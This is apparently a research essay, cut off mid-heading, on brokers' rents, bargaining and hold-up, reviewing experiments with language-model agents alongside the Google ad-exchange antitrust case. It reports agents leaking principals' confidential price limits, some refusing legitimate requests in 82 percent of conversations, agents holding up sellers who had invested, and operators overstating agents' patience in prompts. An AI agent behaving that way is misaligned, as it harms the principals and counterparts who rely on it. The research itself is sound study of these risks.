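Better information always raises the broker's rent here, and all the better-informed brokers lose fewer deals than the one that knows only the ranges. Fairness can therefore conflict with efficiency, because a rule that hides the traders' limits from a monopoly broker protects the traders' share of each deal but may prevent some deals. Traders do better with a broker that knows the thirds than with one that knows only the ranges, because many more deals go through, but they get nothing from a broker that knows everything.

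How much a broker takes depends on its objective as well as its knowledge. Zhang shows that a broker that knows only which third each trader is in could complete every worthwhile deal and still make money. When the buyer is in the top third and the seller in the bottom third, it would buy at 1/3 and sell at 2/3. It would then use half of that profit to subsidize deals between traders in the same third. The broker would keep 11 percent of the possible gains and the traders would get 89 percent, which is better for them than bargaining directly. A broker that wanted only profit would choose the rule in the table instead.

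All of these brokers are critical. Competition from an equally well-informed rival would return most of the surplus to the buyer and seller.

### How much AI agents know, and what they do with it

An assistant that knows its user's budget has one of the two numbers. According to the table, with that number alone, a critical assistant acting for its operator could take half of the possible gains and leave its user with none. A company that runs the agents on both sides, as Anthropic did in Project Deal, could have both numbers. A marketplace operator seeking profit would then have much of what the fully informed broker needs.

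*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested how current language models use such information. In one part of the study, a buyer agent and a seller agent running the same model bargained over a single good without a broker, each instructed to maximize its own gain. In the first condition, the researchers told each agent its own number and the range of the other's. In the second they added only whether a profitable deal existed, and in the third they revealed both numbers.

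When the talks allowed one offer and one reply, sellers running GPT-5.1 who moved first took 69 percent of the surplus if they knew only that a deal was possible, and 97 percent if they knew both numbers. That is close to the share that people in critical positions took in London. Sellers running Grok 4.7 who moved first and knew both numbers kept 99 percent even when the talks allowed six messages. Claude Opus 5.5 also reached lopsided agreements in the shortest talks when it knew both numbers, but it divided the surplus almost evenly when the talks allowed six messages.

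Some results match the theory's prediction of more deals on less equal terms. In four-message talks, full information raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70 to 93 percent. The evenness score for those agreements, where 1 is an equal split and 0 gives everything to one side, fell from 0.84 to 0.24. If all the agreements behind each score had the same split, that split would have gone from 70–30 to about 94–6.

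Information helped most when the agent that had it could also make the offer. In the shortest talks, giving the numbers only to the seller raised sellers' gains for all ten models when the seller moved first. When the buyer moved first, it left sellers no better off, or worse off, for nine of the ten. A better-informed broker that quotes a price to each side has the information and also makes the offers.

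In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, the same information reduced trade. When traders could see everyone's values and costs, sellers asked for more with every model, and buyers offered less with nearly every model. Traders running Claude Opus 5.5 realized 64 percent of the possible gains, down from 95 percent when they knew only how the values and costs ranked. A single broker with the same knowledge would set both prices itself, so it could make sure the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's.

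Erdogan and colleagues also had two agents exchange goods through a mediator, a third instance of the same model, which proposed a trade that each agent could accept or refuse. When the mediator knew exactly how much each agent valued every good, it came close to the largest possible total gain. When it knew less, the agents did better by negotiating directly. The researchers told the mediator to maximize the agents' total gain, and it could keep nothing for itself. The experiment therefore supports the theory's claim that an informed intermediary can enable trades that would otherwise fail, but it could not show whether a selfish one would keep the gains.

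An intermediary may also infer the most a consumer will pay without being told. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had a buyer agent shop for headphones on behalf of six invented consumers, from a graduate student on a tight budget to a wealthy audiophile. They assigned each consumer a maximum price between $50 and $500 but did not tell the agent. Another agent then read the buyer agent's conversation with the seller and estimated the maximum. On average, its estimate rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar the consumer would pay. Removing all clues to the consumer's occupation and lifestyle from the transcript barely weakened this relationship, because the buyer agent's questions and hesitations still revealed the maximum.

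In a second condition, the researchers gave the buyer agent an exact budget and told it to keep it secret. The estimate rose by only $0.21 per dollar. The other side therefore learned less from a confidential number than from a helpful description, even though the number gave the buyer agent more information.

These estimates were still too rough for a broker to take everything. They missed by $48 on average in the first condition, and the average estimate for the student with a $50 limit was $88. A seller who charged that student $88 would have lost the sale. Alavi and Nozari also used a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in every role, so it was interpreting conversations it had produced. But any broker that carries messages between two agents could estimate both agents' limits in the same way.

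Agents sometimes reveal their principals' limits outright. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) gave 13 models confidential instructions, such as the lowest price a car's owner would accept, and had another party press them for the information. Nine models usually refused while still following their principal's legitimate instructions. On test cases held back until the end, these nine leaked a secret in 18 percent of conversations and a private limit in 9 percent. Three other models almost never leaked, but they failed to carry out legitimate requests in 82 percent of conversations. Written rules and extra training each reduced one kind of failure but increased the other.

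Learning a limit through bargaining seems to be harder. In *PrefBench* (2026), language models sold customized vehicles to simulated buyers without being told what the buyers would pay. The models closed more than 99 percent of deals but earned little more than a seller that chose at random, and far less than a simple rule for making concessions. Some models manage it. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the best sellers started far above their cost and came down over several rounds, so more resistant buyers paid less. Buyers who conceded quickly revealed their limits at once.

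An AI broker could therefore come much closer to full information than a stranger, especially if users tell it their limits. Models differ widely in whether they use that advantage. In most of these experiments, they were trading for themselves or for one side.

### When expertise helps the traders

The theory so far concerns what a broker knows about the traders. A broker who is an expert on the good being traded can help them, even if he charges for his expertise. When only the seller knows whether a used car is sound, buyers will pay no more than an average car is worth, so owners of good cars may not sell, a problem economists call adverse selection. *Middlemen as Experts* (Biglaiser 1993) shows, in a fairly general bargaining model, that a middleman can make a market with adverse selection better off in every equilibrium.

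*Intermediaries and product quality in used car markets* applies the idea to dealers. An owner can offer a car to a dealer, who tests it, or sell it directly to a buyer. Buyers know the dealer is an expert with a reputation to protect, so dealers handle better cars on average and charge more for them. At least part of that extra price pays for the car's quality and the dealer's test.

The benefit depends on whether buyers have a reason to believe the expert and on how the expert's presence affects sellers. Biglaiser and Li (2018), in *Middlemen*, modelled a seller who can work to improve a product and a middleman who gets some indication of its quality before deciding whether to buy and resell it. The middleman can raise or lower the seller's effort, which is lowest when the middleman can judge quality perfectly or when there are many middlemen. Adding rivals is a good way to reduce a broker's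 rent, but in this model it can also lower the quality of the goods.

An AI assistant can know both the quality of the goods and the most its user can spend. To find a good lathe, it needs to know a lot about lathes but only roughly what the user can spend. The exact limit matters mainly for bargaining, where knowing it helps the user only if the assistant is loyal and keeps it secret.

### What a commission rewards

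A broker that keeps the difference between two prices profits directly from knowing both the buyer's and the seller's limits. Many human brokers instead receive a percentage of the sale price, which gives them a different reason to misuse what they know. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared houses that estate agents sold for clients with the agents' own houses. After adjusting for recorded differences between the houses, it found that the agents' own sold for 3.7 percent more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

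The way commissions are calculated and split could explain this. Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2017), in *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage*, describe the usual arrangement in the Boston area. The seller of a $500,000 home pays a 5 percent commission, or $25,000. The seller's and buyer's agencies typically receive half each, and each agent keeps about 60 percent of their agency's half, or about $7,500.

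Suppose that waiting another nine or ten days would raise the price by 3.7 percent, or $18,500. The owner would gain $17,575 after commission. The seller's agent would gain $277.50 and would have to pay for the extra showings and advertising out of that. If waiting carried even a 4 percent risk of losing the $7,500 commission, the agent would do better to recommend the first offer. An agent who owns the house has good reason to wait because they keep most of the increase.

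The incentive would produce this combination of a higher price and a longer wait. But agents might also own better houses in ways the records miss, or be more patient than their clients.

The same percentage fee discourages stalling for a lower price. If the lathe broker keeps the difference between the two prices, delaying until the seller settles for 62 instead of 70 earns it another 8. If it receives 5 percent of the seller's price, the same delay costs it 0.40 and postpones its payment. An AI agent on commission would have a similar reason to close quickly, though probably a weaker one, since software can negotiate for another week at very little expense. Changing how a broker is paid to remedy one abuse can therefore lead to another.

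Commissions also affect which house an agent recommends. Barwick and colleagues studied 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011. Buyers' agents saw the commission each listing offered them, but buyers did not. Most listings offered 2 or 2.5 percent. Those that offered less than 2.5 percent were 5 percent less likely to sell and took 12 percent longer to sell, with little difference in price.

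On a $500,000 home, a buyer's agent earns $1,500 more from a 2.5 percent commission than from a 2 percent one, after the agency's cut. At a fixed rate of 2.5 percent, the agent would earn that much more only if the client bought a home that cost $100,000 more. The agent therefore has a much stronger reason to steer the buyer towards a listing with a higher commission than to push up the price.

The researchers tested two other explanations. Sellers' agents might work less hard on low-commission homes, so the researchers compared listings by the same agent in the same year that would pay that agent nearly the same amount but offered the buyer's agent different commissions. Sellers who choose low commissions might be more patient, so the researchers also compared listings by the same seller. The gap remained in both cases. It was widest for the lowest commissions, as expected if agents were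 steering buyers. The study measured what happened to the listings, so it doesn't show how many buyers ended up with a worse home.

This kind of steering can protect rents even where no broker is critical. The Boston area had many agencies, and new ones could enter easily, yet 5 percent had been the usual commission since 1940. Agencies that charged less were much less likely to grow large. A seller who chose a cheaper agency risked losing buyers whose agents preferred a larger commission, so cutting prices won brokers less business than it would in most markets.

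## When does holding up a deal pay, and do AI agents do it?

Hold-up works on traders who have already spent money they can recover only through this deal. Other traders can usually refuse a broker's commission they dislike and lose only the deal. Yao and colleagues tested whether AI agents exploit traders who have already spent the money, using a game that Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) had tried on people in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*

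In one version, an aquarium wants to buy a seawater treatment unit. A standard unit is worth $10,000 to the aquarium. For $8,000, the seller can first adapt the unit to fit the aquarium's tank walls, which raises its value to $22,000. Nobody else wants the unit in either form. The deal creates a surplus of $14,000 if the seller adapts the unit and $10,000 otherwise. The aquarium can see whether the seller adapted the unit, but no court could verify it, so a contract can't make the price depend on it.

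### Solving the game backwards

Economists solve such games by backward induction. They work out what a self-interested player would do at the last decision, then use that answer to predict the decision before it, and so on back to the start.

Suppose first that there is no contract. The seller decides whether to adapt the unit, the buyer names a price, and the seller accepts or refuses. A seller who has adapted the unit loses 8 by refusing an offer of 1 but only 7 by accepting it, so the seller accepts. The buyer therefore offers almost nothing, whether or not the seller has adapted the unit. A seller who foresees this does not adapt it, and the buyer gets a standard unit almost free.

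The buyer gains about 10 this way. If the seller had adapted the unit without expecting the low offer, the buyer would have gained nearly 22. If the buyer could bind itself to pay 9 for an adapted unit, it would gain 13 and the seller would gain 1. Hold-up is therefore profitable only against someone who has already invested. A buyer that sellers expect to do this earns less than one that can make a believable promise.

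A fixed price of 15 does not help. The seller would receive 15 either way, so it would not spend the 8. The buyer would expect to pay 15 for a standard unit worth 10 and would therefore refuse to sign.

An option works better. It gives the buyer the right to buy at 15 after seeing the unit, and rules out any later sale if the buyer declines. The buyer would gain 7 by buying an adapted unit and lose 5 by buying a standard one. The seller must therefore adapt the unit to make a sale, and by doing so also earns 7 after costs.

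This protection disappears if the buyer can decline the option and then make its own offer. The buyer gains 7 by buying the adapted unit at 15, but 21 by declining and offering 1. The seller has already spent the 8, so it would again accept. In theory, this renegotiable option is no better than no contract.

The price of a non-renegotiable option must be below the adapted unit's value, so that the buyer will buy that unit, and above the standard unit's value, so that the buyer won't buy the standard one instead. It must also exceed the seller's cost of adapting. If *c* is that cost, *L* the standard unit's value, *H* the adapted unit's value and *K* the option price, the condition is max(*L*, *c*) < *K* < *H*. Here, any price between 10 and 22 would work.

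The buyer also has to agree to the contract. At a price of 15, the buyer gains 7, less than the 10 it could get without a contract. A buyer free to trade without one would sign only at a price below about 12. At 11, for example, the buyer would gain 11 and the seller 3. In the experiments, refusing the contract meant no trade, which made 15 acceptable.

### What people and AI agents did

The table compares the predictions with what people and AI agents chose. The last two columns give the share of buyer-seller pairs in which the seller adapted the unit.

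| Contract | What adapting adds to the seller's profit, in theory | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8 | 41.5% | 0% |
| None, but the seller and buyer see a "usual" price of 15 | −8 | not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price of 15 | −8 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option at 15, no renegotiation | +7 | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option at 15, renegotiation allowed | −8 | 67.2% | 0% |

The human results come from an experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz with 960 participants across all treatments. Many sellers invested where theory predicted that none would, and the renegotiable option made them considerably more willing to invest. Concern for the other side's payoff does not easily explain the increase, because the buyer could set the price freely both with the renegotiable option and with no contract. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract served as a reference point for what each side felt entitled to.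 Bartling and Schmidt (2012), in *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, later found experimental evidence that an initial contract changes how people behave when they renegotiate.

The AI agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with instructions to maximize their own side's profit. Yao and colleagues wrote 96 scenarios from 32 lines of business and tripled all the amounts in half of the scenarios. They ran each scenario under the five contracts with three pairings of models, for 1,440 games in total. Sellers adapted the unit in all 288 games with the non-renegotiable option and in none of the others. Under the fixed price, every buyer refused to sign.

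One Claude seller with a renegotiable option explained that, whether or not it adapted the unit, "the buyer gains more by declining the option and offering about 0". Telling the agents that the usual price was 15 had no effect either, so just naming a figure did not give them the reference point that people may have taken from a contract.

No seller in the games adapted a unit without protection, so the researchers tested separately how buyer agents would treat a seller who did. In 768 tests, no buyer offered more than 1 for an adapted unit, even when it was worth 66, and none exercised the renegotiable option. At those prices, the seller would have lost nearly the whole cost of adapting.

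To test whether the instruction to maximize profit caused this behaviour, the researchers ran another 1,152 games, half of them without that instruction. Investment rates did not change. The test was fairly mild, since the prompts still described a commercial deal and gave every payoff. An instruction to treat suppliers fairly might have had more effect.

The models might also have been repeating a textbook answer, since hold-up is a standard topic in economics. To test this, the researchers changed the numbers in 384 further games. In one scenario, adapting the unit cost 8, the standard unit was worth 14 to the buyer, the adapted unit was worth 42, and the option price was 10. The buyer would profit from buying even the standard unit at that price, so the seller would gain nothing by spending 8 to adapt it. A seller that had simply learned that options protect investment would still adapt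 the unit, but none of the 48 sellers given numbers of this kind did so.

In other scenarios, adapting the unit would secure a sale at a loss. For example, the seller would spend 30 to earn 21. No seller adapted the unit in these scenarios either, but only nine games reached that decision, all with Claude as the seller. In the other games, at least one side had already declined a contract that would have earned it nothing.

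The last test reversed the roles, with the buyer investing and a pricing program acting as the seller. In one scenario, a film studio could equip its stage to one of four levels for a supplier's motion-capture system.

| Level | Cost to the studio | Value of the service |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 1 | 15 | 145 |
| 2 | 30 | 167.5 |
| 3 | 45 | 172.5 |

If the program set the price, the studio would get only 0.5 before its costs, so it should invest nothing. If the studio set the price, it could pay 0.5 and would earn the most, 137, at level 2. Both leading models chose the most profitable level in all 768 of their decisions.

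Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, also invested nothing in nearly every case when the program set the price. But when they set the price themselves and knew only the rules, Haiku gave up an average of 32 and Luna 89, out of a best possible profit that averaged 137. Luna's main mistake was offering far more than the minimum the program would have accepted. Stronger models may therefore be better at holding up others, although two smaller models are weak evidence for a trend.

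These results come from very restricted games. The prompts listed every amount and specified that the agents would never meet again. The agents could communicate only through their moves, so they could not make promises, which Yao and colleagues note had reduced hold-up in earlier experiments with people. Every game between two agents included GPT-6.1 Sol. The comparison with people is loose because participants in the earlier study played for real money in a laboratory. Still, a contract that works partly because people feel bound by it gave no protection in these games.

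### Why patience is worth money

Stalling can work even if the victim has made no investment. A party that loses less from delay can demand more because the other party is keener to settle. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analyses this with two players who take turns proposing how to divide a sum.

A discount factor measures a player's patience. A player with a factor of 0.9 values 100 in the next round as much as 90 now. Suppose the lathe's seller has a factor of 0.99, and the buyer, who needs the machine soon, has a factor of 0.9. *P* is the share the seller keeps when the seller proposes, and *Q* is the share the buyer keeps when the buyer proposes.

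Each proposer has to offer the other just enough to make waiting for another round pointless. If the seller proposes, the buyer could wait and get *Q* in the next round, which is worth 0.9*Q* now. The same reasoning applies when the buyer proposes, which gives two equations:

1 − *P* = 0.9*Q*

1 − *Q* = 0.99*P*

The solution is *P* = 0.1/0.109, or about 92 percent, and *Q* = 0.01/0.109, or about 9 percent. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Roldán, 2017) gives the general formula, in which a proposer with discount factor δ₁ facing an opponent with factor δ₂ keeps a share of (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). Of the lathe's surplus of 40, the patient seller would get about 36.7 by proposing first and 36.3 by letting the buyer propose. The split here depends mostly on the difference in patience and very little on who proposes first.

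The result can be even more extreme if each round of waiting costs each player a fixed amount. Rubinstein proved that the player who proposes first then gets the whole sum if their cost is lower.

In this model, both players can work out how the bargaining would end, so the first proposer makes an offer that the other accepts immediately. A broker could therefore profit from its ability to stall without delaying a deal. If the lathe's seller, who needed cash by the end of the month, had understood the situation from the start, the broker could have got the price of 62 on the first day.

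### What causes real delay

Actual delay needs a further cause, such as private information. Cramton (1992), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, modelled a buyer and seller who each know only their own preferences. A trader who expects a small gain loses less by waiting, so a long wait before making an offer credibly signals a strong bargaining position. Traders with more to gain concede sooner. Every worthwhile trade eventually happens, but the traders lose part of its value while they wait.

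A reputation for toughness can also cause delay. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, added a small chance that each player is obstinate and will never accept less than a certain share. Players who aren't obstinate then have a reason to pretend they are, and the bargaining becomes a contest over who gives in first.

Suppose both sides demand 60 percent of the surplus, and delay reduces the value of a deal by about 10 percent a day. A player who gives in gets 40 percent, so a player who waits a day before giving in loses 4 percentage points. A player who waits until the other gives in gains 20 points. Waiting and giving in are therefore equally attractive if the other player has about a one-in-five chance of giving in each day. In equilibrium, both give in at this rate. If each player initially had a 5 percent chance of being obstinate, anyone still holding out after 15 days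 must be obstinate.

Players who are only pretending to be obstinate expect to get 40 percent each, the same as if they had given in on the first day. The contest wastes the other 20 percent. But neither player can safely abandon it alone, because an opponent who knew that a player would give in would always wait. The delay disappears as the chance of real obstinacy falls to zero.

*Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) found that when obstinate players were introduced into a laboratory version of the game, other participants imitated them. An operator could go further by building an AI agent that really is obstinate.

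A party can also profit from the delay itself. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) models players whose income during a disagreement depends on their actions in the meantime, which makes delay possible even between rational players who know everything about each other. An agent that earned interest on a buyer's deposit would have a simpler version of this motive, as do some intermediaries in currency and blockchain markets.

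### How long AI agents hold out

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) is the largest test of timing in bargaining between AI agents, covering 9,840 negotiations by models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had at most ten rounds to agree on the size of an order and the payment for it. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the goods would be high or low. Each agent knew both sides' discount factors.

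In theory, rational players would need 1.25 rounds on average. In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, where each model played against a copy of itself, the agents took 2.98 rounds. They reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time and achieved 95.4 percent of the best possible surplus before discounting for delay. After discounting, they kept 66 percent, compared with 96 percent for rational players.

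That loss depends on the discount factors in the prompts, which greatly reduced the deal's value with each round. A real round between AI agents takes seconds, so Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test. Delay would cause a loss this large only if each round also had to wait for something slower, such as human approval.

In most cases, the extra rounds seem to result from the sellers' opening offers rather than deliberate stalling. A rational seller who moves first would make an offer that suits a high-demand buyer. That buyer would accept at once, while a low-demand buyer would make a counter-offer in the second round. AI sellers instead opened with an order of about 60 units, midway between the 80 that suited high-demand buyers and the 40 that suited low-demand buyers, and then had to adjust. When the researchers removed discounting, the agents took 4.02 rounds, compared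 with 3.39 in comparable games with discounting.

Holding out may sometimes have paid, though. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, negotiations averaged 2.46 rounds and the seller earned an average of $931. With the roles reversed, negotiations averaged 2.03 rounds and the seller earned $680. Liang and Xu attribute the difference to the stronger model's willingness to wait, but that model may also have made better offers.

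The bargaining experiment by Erdogan and colleagues gives a clearer sign that agents push harder when the other side has no time left to bargain. Each negotiation had six messages, and the sixth could only accept or refuse an offer, so the fifth was the last chance to make one. GPT-5.1 agents made an offer in the fifth message in 57 percent of negotiations when they knew each other's limits, but in 17 percent when they knew only that a deal was possible. With full information, 77 percent of these final offers demanded a larger share than the agent's previous proposal, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

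#### Telling an agent to be patient

An operator can choose how patient its agent will be, regardless of how much delay hurts the operator. In the main negotiations Liang and Xu studied, a patient buyer (discount factor 0.9) facing an impatient seller (0.4) got 71 percent of the surplus. When the discount factors were swapped, the buyer got 40 percent. Theory predicted 91 and 13 percent. The buyer therefore got a larger share when it was more patient, but the agents divided the surplus more evenly than rational players would have.

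Liang and Xu report that, of the variation four factors explained in how the agents divided the surplus, patience accounted for 90 percent. But the four factors together explained only about 15 percent of the total variation, so most of it had other causes. One was the choice of model. When leading models from different companies negotiated with each other, swapping their roles moved the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points.

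An operator might earn more by overstating its agent's patience in the prompt. When a seller's real discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more on average with a prompt that gave it as 0.9. When the real factor was 0.9, every model did best with the true number. The best setting for buyers varied more, and some did better with a prompt that understated their patience.

The other agent saw the chosen number and had no reason to doubt it. In a real negotiation, an operator would have to make its agent's patience believable, perhaps by letting the agent walk away from a few deals. The experiment also changed one side's patience while keeping the other's fixed. If both operators exaggerated their agents' patience, they might only create more delay.

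### From two parties to three

In all these experiments on hold-up and delay, the agents dealt with each other directly. The experiments show what agents can do with bargaining power, but none tested an intermediary, which takes its share from a deal between two others.

The closest experiments put a helpful third agent between two parties. The mediator in the study by Erdogan and colleagues could keep nothing for itself. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compared AI and human mediators in disputes between buyers and sellers. The AI mediators suggested trade-offs significantly more often, and sellers did better with them when the dispute left more room for mutually beneficial compromises. Neither experiment measured what a mediator would take for itself if it could. In Vending-Bench, the agent in the middle does have a profit to pursue, because it runs a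 simulated vending business.

A direct test of hold-up would need an intermediary that profits from the deal and can change its terms after one of the traders has invested. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that AI intermediaries would hold up deals is an inference from the two-party game.

Suppose a merchant can spend 8 to rebuild its stock and ordering systems around one shopping agent. The surplus from sales through that agent would then rise from 10 to 22. The agent's operator collects the customers' payments, deducts a commission and passes the rest to the merchant. Once the merchant has spent the 8, the operator, like the aquarium, has the power to decide how much the merchant receives. Several conditions determine whether it can use that power as the aquarium would.

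#### The merchant's alternatives

The merchant may have many agents to choose from before the rebuild but depend on a single one afterwards. *Does the Fundamental Transformation Deter Trade* explains that Oliver Williamson called this change a "fundamental transformation".

In general, the investment is safe if it improves the merchant's alternatives by at least as much as it costs. Having another way to sell is not enough. Suppose the merchant could earn 5 through other channels, with or without the rebuild. The operator would have to leave it at least 5, but after paying 8 for the rebuild, the merchant could lose 3 instead of earning the 5 it would have made without rebuilding. If rival agents could also use the new systems, and this raised the merchant's other earnings to 14, it would keep at least 6 after costs.

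#### The power to change the terms

The operator must also be able to change the terms after the rebuild. A contract that fixes the commission may not prevent this. The operator could still show the merchant's products to fewer customers, delay its orders or threaten not to renew the contract, and offer to stop in return for a higher commission. Such threats would serve the same purpose as declining the renegotiable option.

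The operator also needs to be able to refuse a merchant's deal without losing much, by sending customers to a similar merchant instead. If customers insist on the first merchant's products, a refusal hurts the operator too, and it might end up splitting the surplus with the merchant.

Even an equal split can prevent the investment. The merchant would receive 11 of the 22 and have 3 left after paying 8 for the rebuild, compared with 5 of the 10 if it didn't rebuild. Because the merchant pays the full cost but gets only half of the added 12, it needs a promise of at least two-thirds of the added value to go ahead. An AI agent that always divided gains equally would seem fair in each negotiation but still discourage merchants from investing.

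It also matters whom the investment benefits. The rebuild makes the merchant more valuable to the operator, just as adapting the unit made it more valuable to the aquarium. If the rebuild mainly reduced the merchant's own costs, a contract that both sides could renegotiate might protect the investment. Yao and colleagues cite theoretical work from the 1990s that found this for investments that directly benefit the investor.

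#### Whose profit the agent pursues

A shopping agent that works only for its customers might use the merchant's weak position to get the customers lower prices. The two-party results apply quite directly to that case, with the customers in the aquarium's place. The agent holds up the merchant, but its operator collects no rent. To profit, the operator has to raise its commission or have the agent bargain on the operator's behalf.

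Each agent in the experiment represented a single company. An agent with instructions from both its operator and its customers may behave differently, because the customers would also lose if the higher commission drove a good merchant away. Researchers have not yet tested how models resolve that conflict between operator and customers in a hold-up.

An intermediary has some advantages that the aquarium lacked. It may be able to hold up the customers too, if they cannot take their stored records elsewhere. It can also disguise the hold-up, because a merchant who deals with customers only through the agent may not know whether they want lower prices or the operator is keeping more for itself. The aquarium could not do this because the seller knew exactly what the treatment unit was worth to the aquarium.

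### When repeated dealing prevents hold-up

The agents in the hold-up experiment knew they would never meet again. But most intermediaries want repeat business, which can make restraint profitable.

Suppose the aquarium buys a new unit every year and has promised to pay 9 if the seller adapts it. The aquarium gains 13 a year if it keeps the promise. If it broke the promise and paid almost nothing, it would gain 22 that year. If the seller then never adapted another unit, the aquarium would gain 10 a year from then on. Breaking the promise therefore brings an extra 9 now and costs 3 in each later year.

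With a discount factor of δ, those later losses are worth 3δ/(1 − δ) today, which is more than the immediate gain if δ is greater than 0.75. δ also has to account for the chance that the relationship ends. A buyer who values next year's money at 90 percent of this year's, but sees only an 80 percent chance of dealing with the seller again, has an effective δ of 0.72 and would break the promise.

The merchant's rebuild is harder to protect in this way because it happens only once, and afterwards the operator no longer needs that merchant to invest. The operator might still refrain from holding up the merchant for fear of discouraging others and losing the benefit of many future rebuilds, but only if the other merchants would find out. This risk is smaller if the operator negotiates a separate, confidential commission with each merchant.

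A merchant could try to predict an agent's behavior by asking what it would offer a supplier who had already invested, as the researchers did with their buyer agents. A good answer would provide only limited reassurance, because the operator could change the agent's instructions or replace the model after the merchant had paid for the rebuild.

Reputation can also encourage hold-up. An operator that deals with thousands of merchants may gain by refusing every request for better terms, even when a refusal loses it a profitable deal, because other merchants learn not to ask. The operator has more reason for restraint while it still needs merchants to build systems for its agent. Once most have built them, it may gain more from a reputation for toughness than from one for keeping promises.

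## What have automated intermediaries taken in existing markets?

Software arranged deals between buyers and sellers long before language models could negotiate. Lawsuits, data requests and public ledgers have revealed some of what these intermediaries earn in online advertising, ride-hailing, currency dealing and trading on the Ethereum blockchain.

### Google's advertising exchange

When someone opens a news page, the publisher often sells the advertising space before the page finishes loading. Google can handle every stage of the sale. Advertisers bid through its buying tool, AdWords (now Google Ads). Publishers manage their space with its ad server, DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP). Google's exchange, AdX, runs the auction. If a winning bid of $1.00 reaches AdX, AdX typically keeps 20 cents and the publisher receives 80. AdWords charges a separate fee.

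In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema, of the federal court in eastern Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for ad exchanges and publishers' ad servers. She treated the exchange's 20 percent fee as evidence of market power, because Google had kept it at that level for years when competition should have lowered it. Rival exchanges existed, but Google had tied its exchange, AdX, to its ad server, DFP. A publisher that wanted live bids from AdWords advertisers had to use both, which made Google close to a critical intermediary for those advertisers.

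Google also changed the auction rules to favour its own exchange. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) names three of these policies: First Look, Last Look and Unified Pricing Rules.

First Look let AdX buy an ad space before other exchanges could bid for it. The ad server used a rival exchange's past average as its estimate of what the rival would pay. If that average was $1.00, AdX could buy the space for slightly more, even when the rival would have paid $1.60 to reach that reader.

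Publishers responded with header bidding, which collects rivals' live bids before the ad server runs its auction. Last Look then let AdX see the best of those bids and beat it by a cent. Suppose a rival bids $1.50 and AdX could pay the publisher up to $2.00. Without seeing the rival's bid, AdX might offer $1.70. With Last Look it offers $1.51, so the publisher gets 19 cents less.

AdX could also vary its take from one auction to the next, under a program called dynamic revenue share. Suppose a publisher will accept no less than $1.00 and the highest bid on AdX is $1.10. With its usual 20 percent take, AdX would pass on only 88 cents and lose the sale, so it lowers its take to 10 cents. The next ad space attracts a bid of $2.00, and AdX takes 52 cents, or 26 percent. Its average across the two sales is still 20 percent. AdX can take the larger share without losing the second sale if Google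 knows that no rival will pay the publisher more than $1.48. The program therefore won sales from rivals without reducing Google's average take.

In 2019 Google gave up Last Look and introduced Unified Pricing Rules, which prohibited publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges. Some publishers had been doing this, which sent more sales to AdX's rivals.

Google argues that it earns its share. In its proposal for remedies, Google (2025) told the court that it had "invested immensely" in technology that matches advertisers with publishers, and quoted the judge's remark that digital advertising had been "the lifeblood of the Internet". The company has also said that publishers choose its tools because they are simple, affordable and effective. These claims can be true even if part of the 20 percent is rent, as with the useful middleman in Dentler's model. The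 court did not need to calculate how large that part was to reach its ruling.

#### The remedy

The Justice Department and 17 states wanted to break up the business, but Brinkema refused in a two-page order on 2 September 2026. She rejected a sale of AdX, the release of the code for DFP's final auction, and a possible later sale of the rest of DFP, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quotes her conclusion that a sale was "neither realistic nor needed".

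She ordered changes in conduct instead. According to the Department of Justice (2026), AdX must send live bids to competing ad servers, and both AdX and DFP must work with Prebid, an open-source system for header bidding. AdWords must no longer favour Google's own exchange and ad server, although Montoya notes that it can still send bids there when that serves an advertiser's instructions about returns. Google offered several concessions during and after the remedies trial, including a promise to disclose how its auctions work.

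The two sides disagreed mainly about whether such rules can restrain a company that keeps its position and its motive to exploit it. The plaintiffs presented evidence that Google had repeatedly dropped one way of favouring itself and then found another. Brinkema answered that a remedy does not have to make future violations impossible, and that data sharing and open connections could achieve the same result as a sale with less disruption. She also thought that AI might threaten the market for open-web display advertising, which counted against a break-up.

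Montoya considers the result weak. The rules last six years, not the fifteen the plaintiffs requested. They don't cover DV360, Google's buying tool for large advertisers, and the judge rejected almost all the proposed protections against retaliation. The rules' effect will depend largely on the monitor and technical committee that are to oversee compliance.

The European Commission takes a different view of the same conduct and believes that only the sale of part of Google's services would solve the problem, according to Constantin (2026) in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*. In the United States, Brinkema gave the parties until 2 October to submit a joint final judgment, according to PPC Land's *Digital Content Next says Google must now deliver ad tech fixes*. The Department of Justice called the ruling a victory but said in mid-September that it was still considering its options.

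### Uber's variable cut

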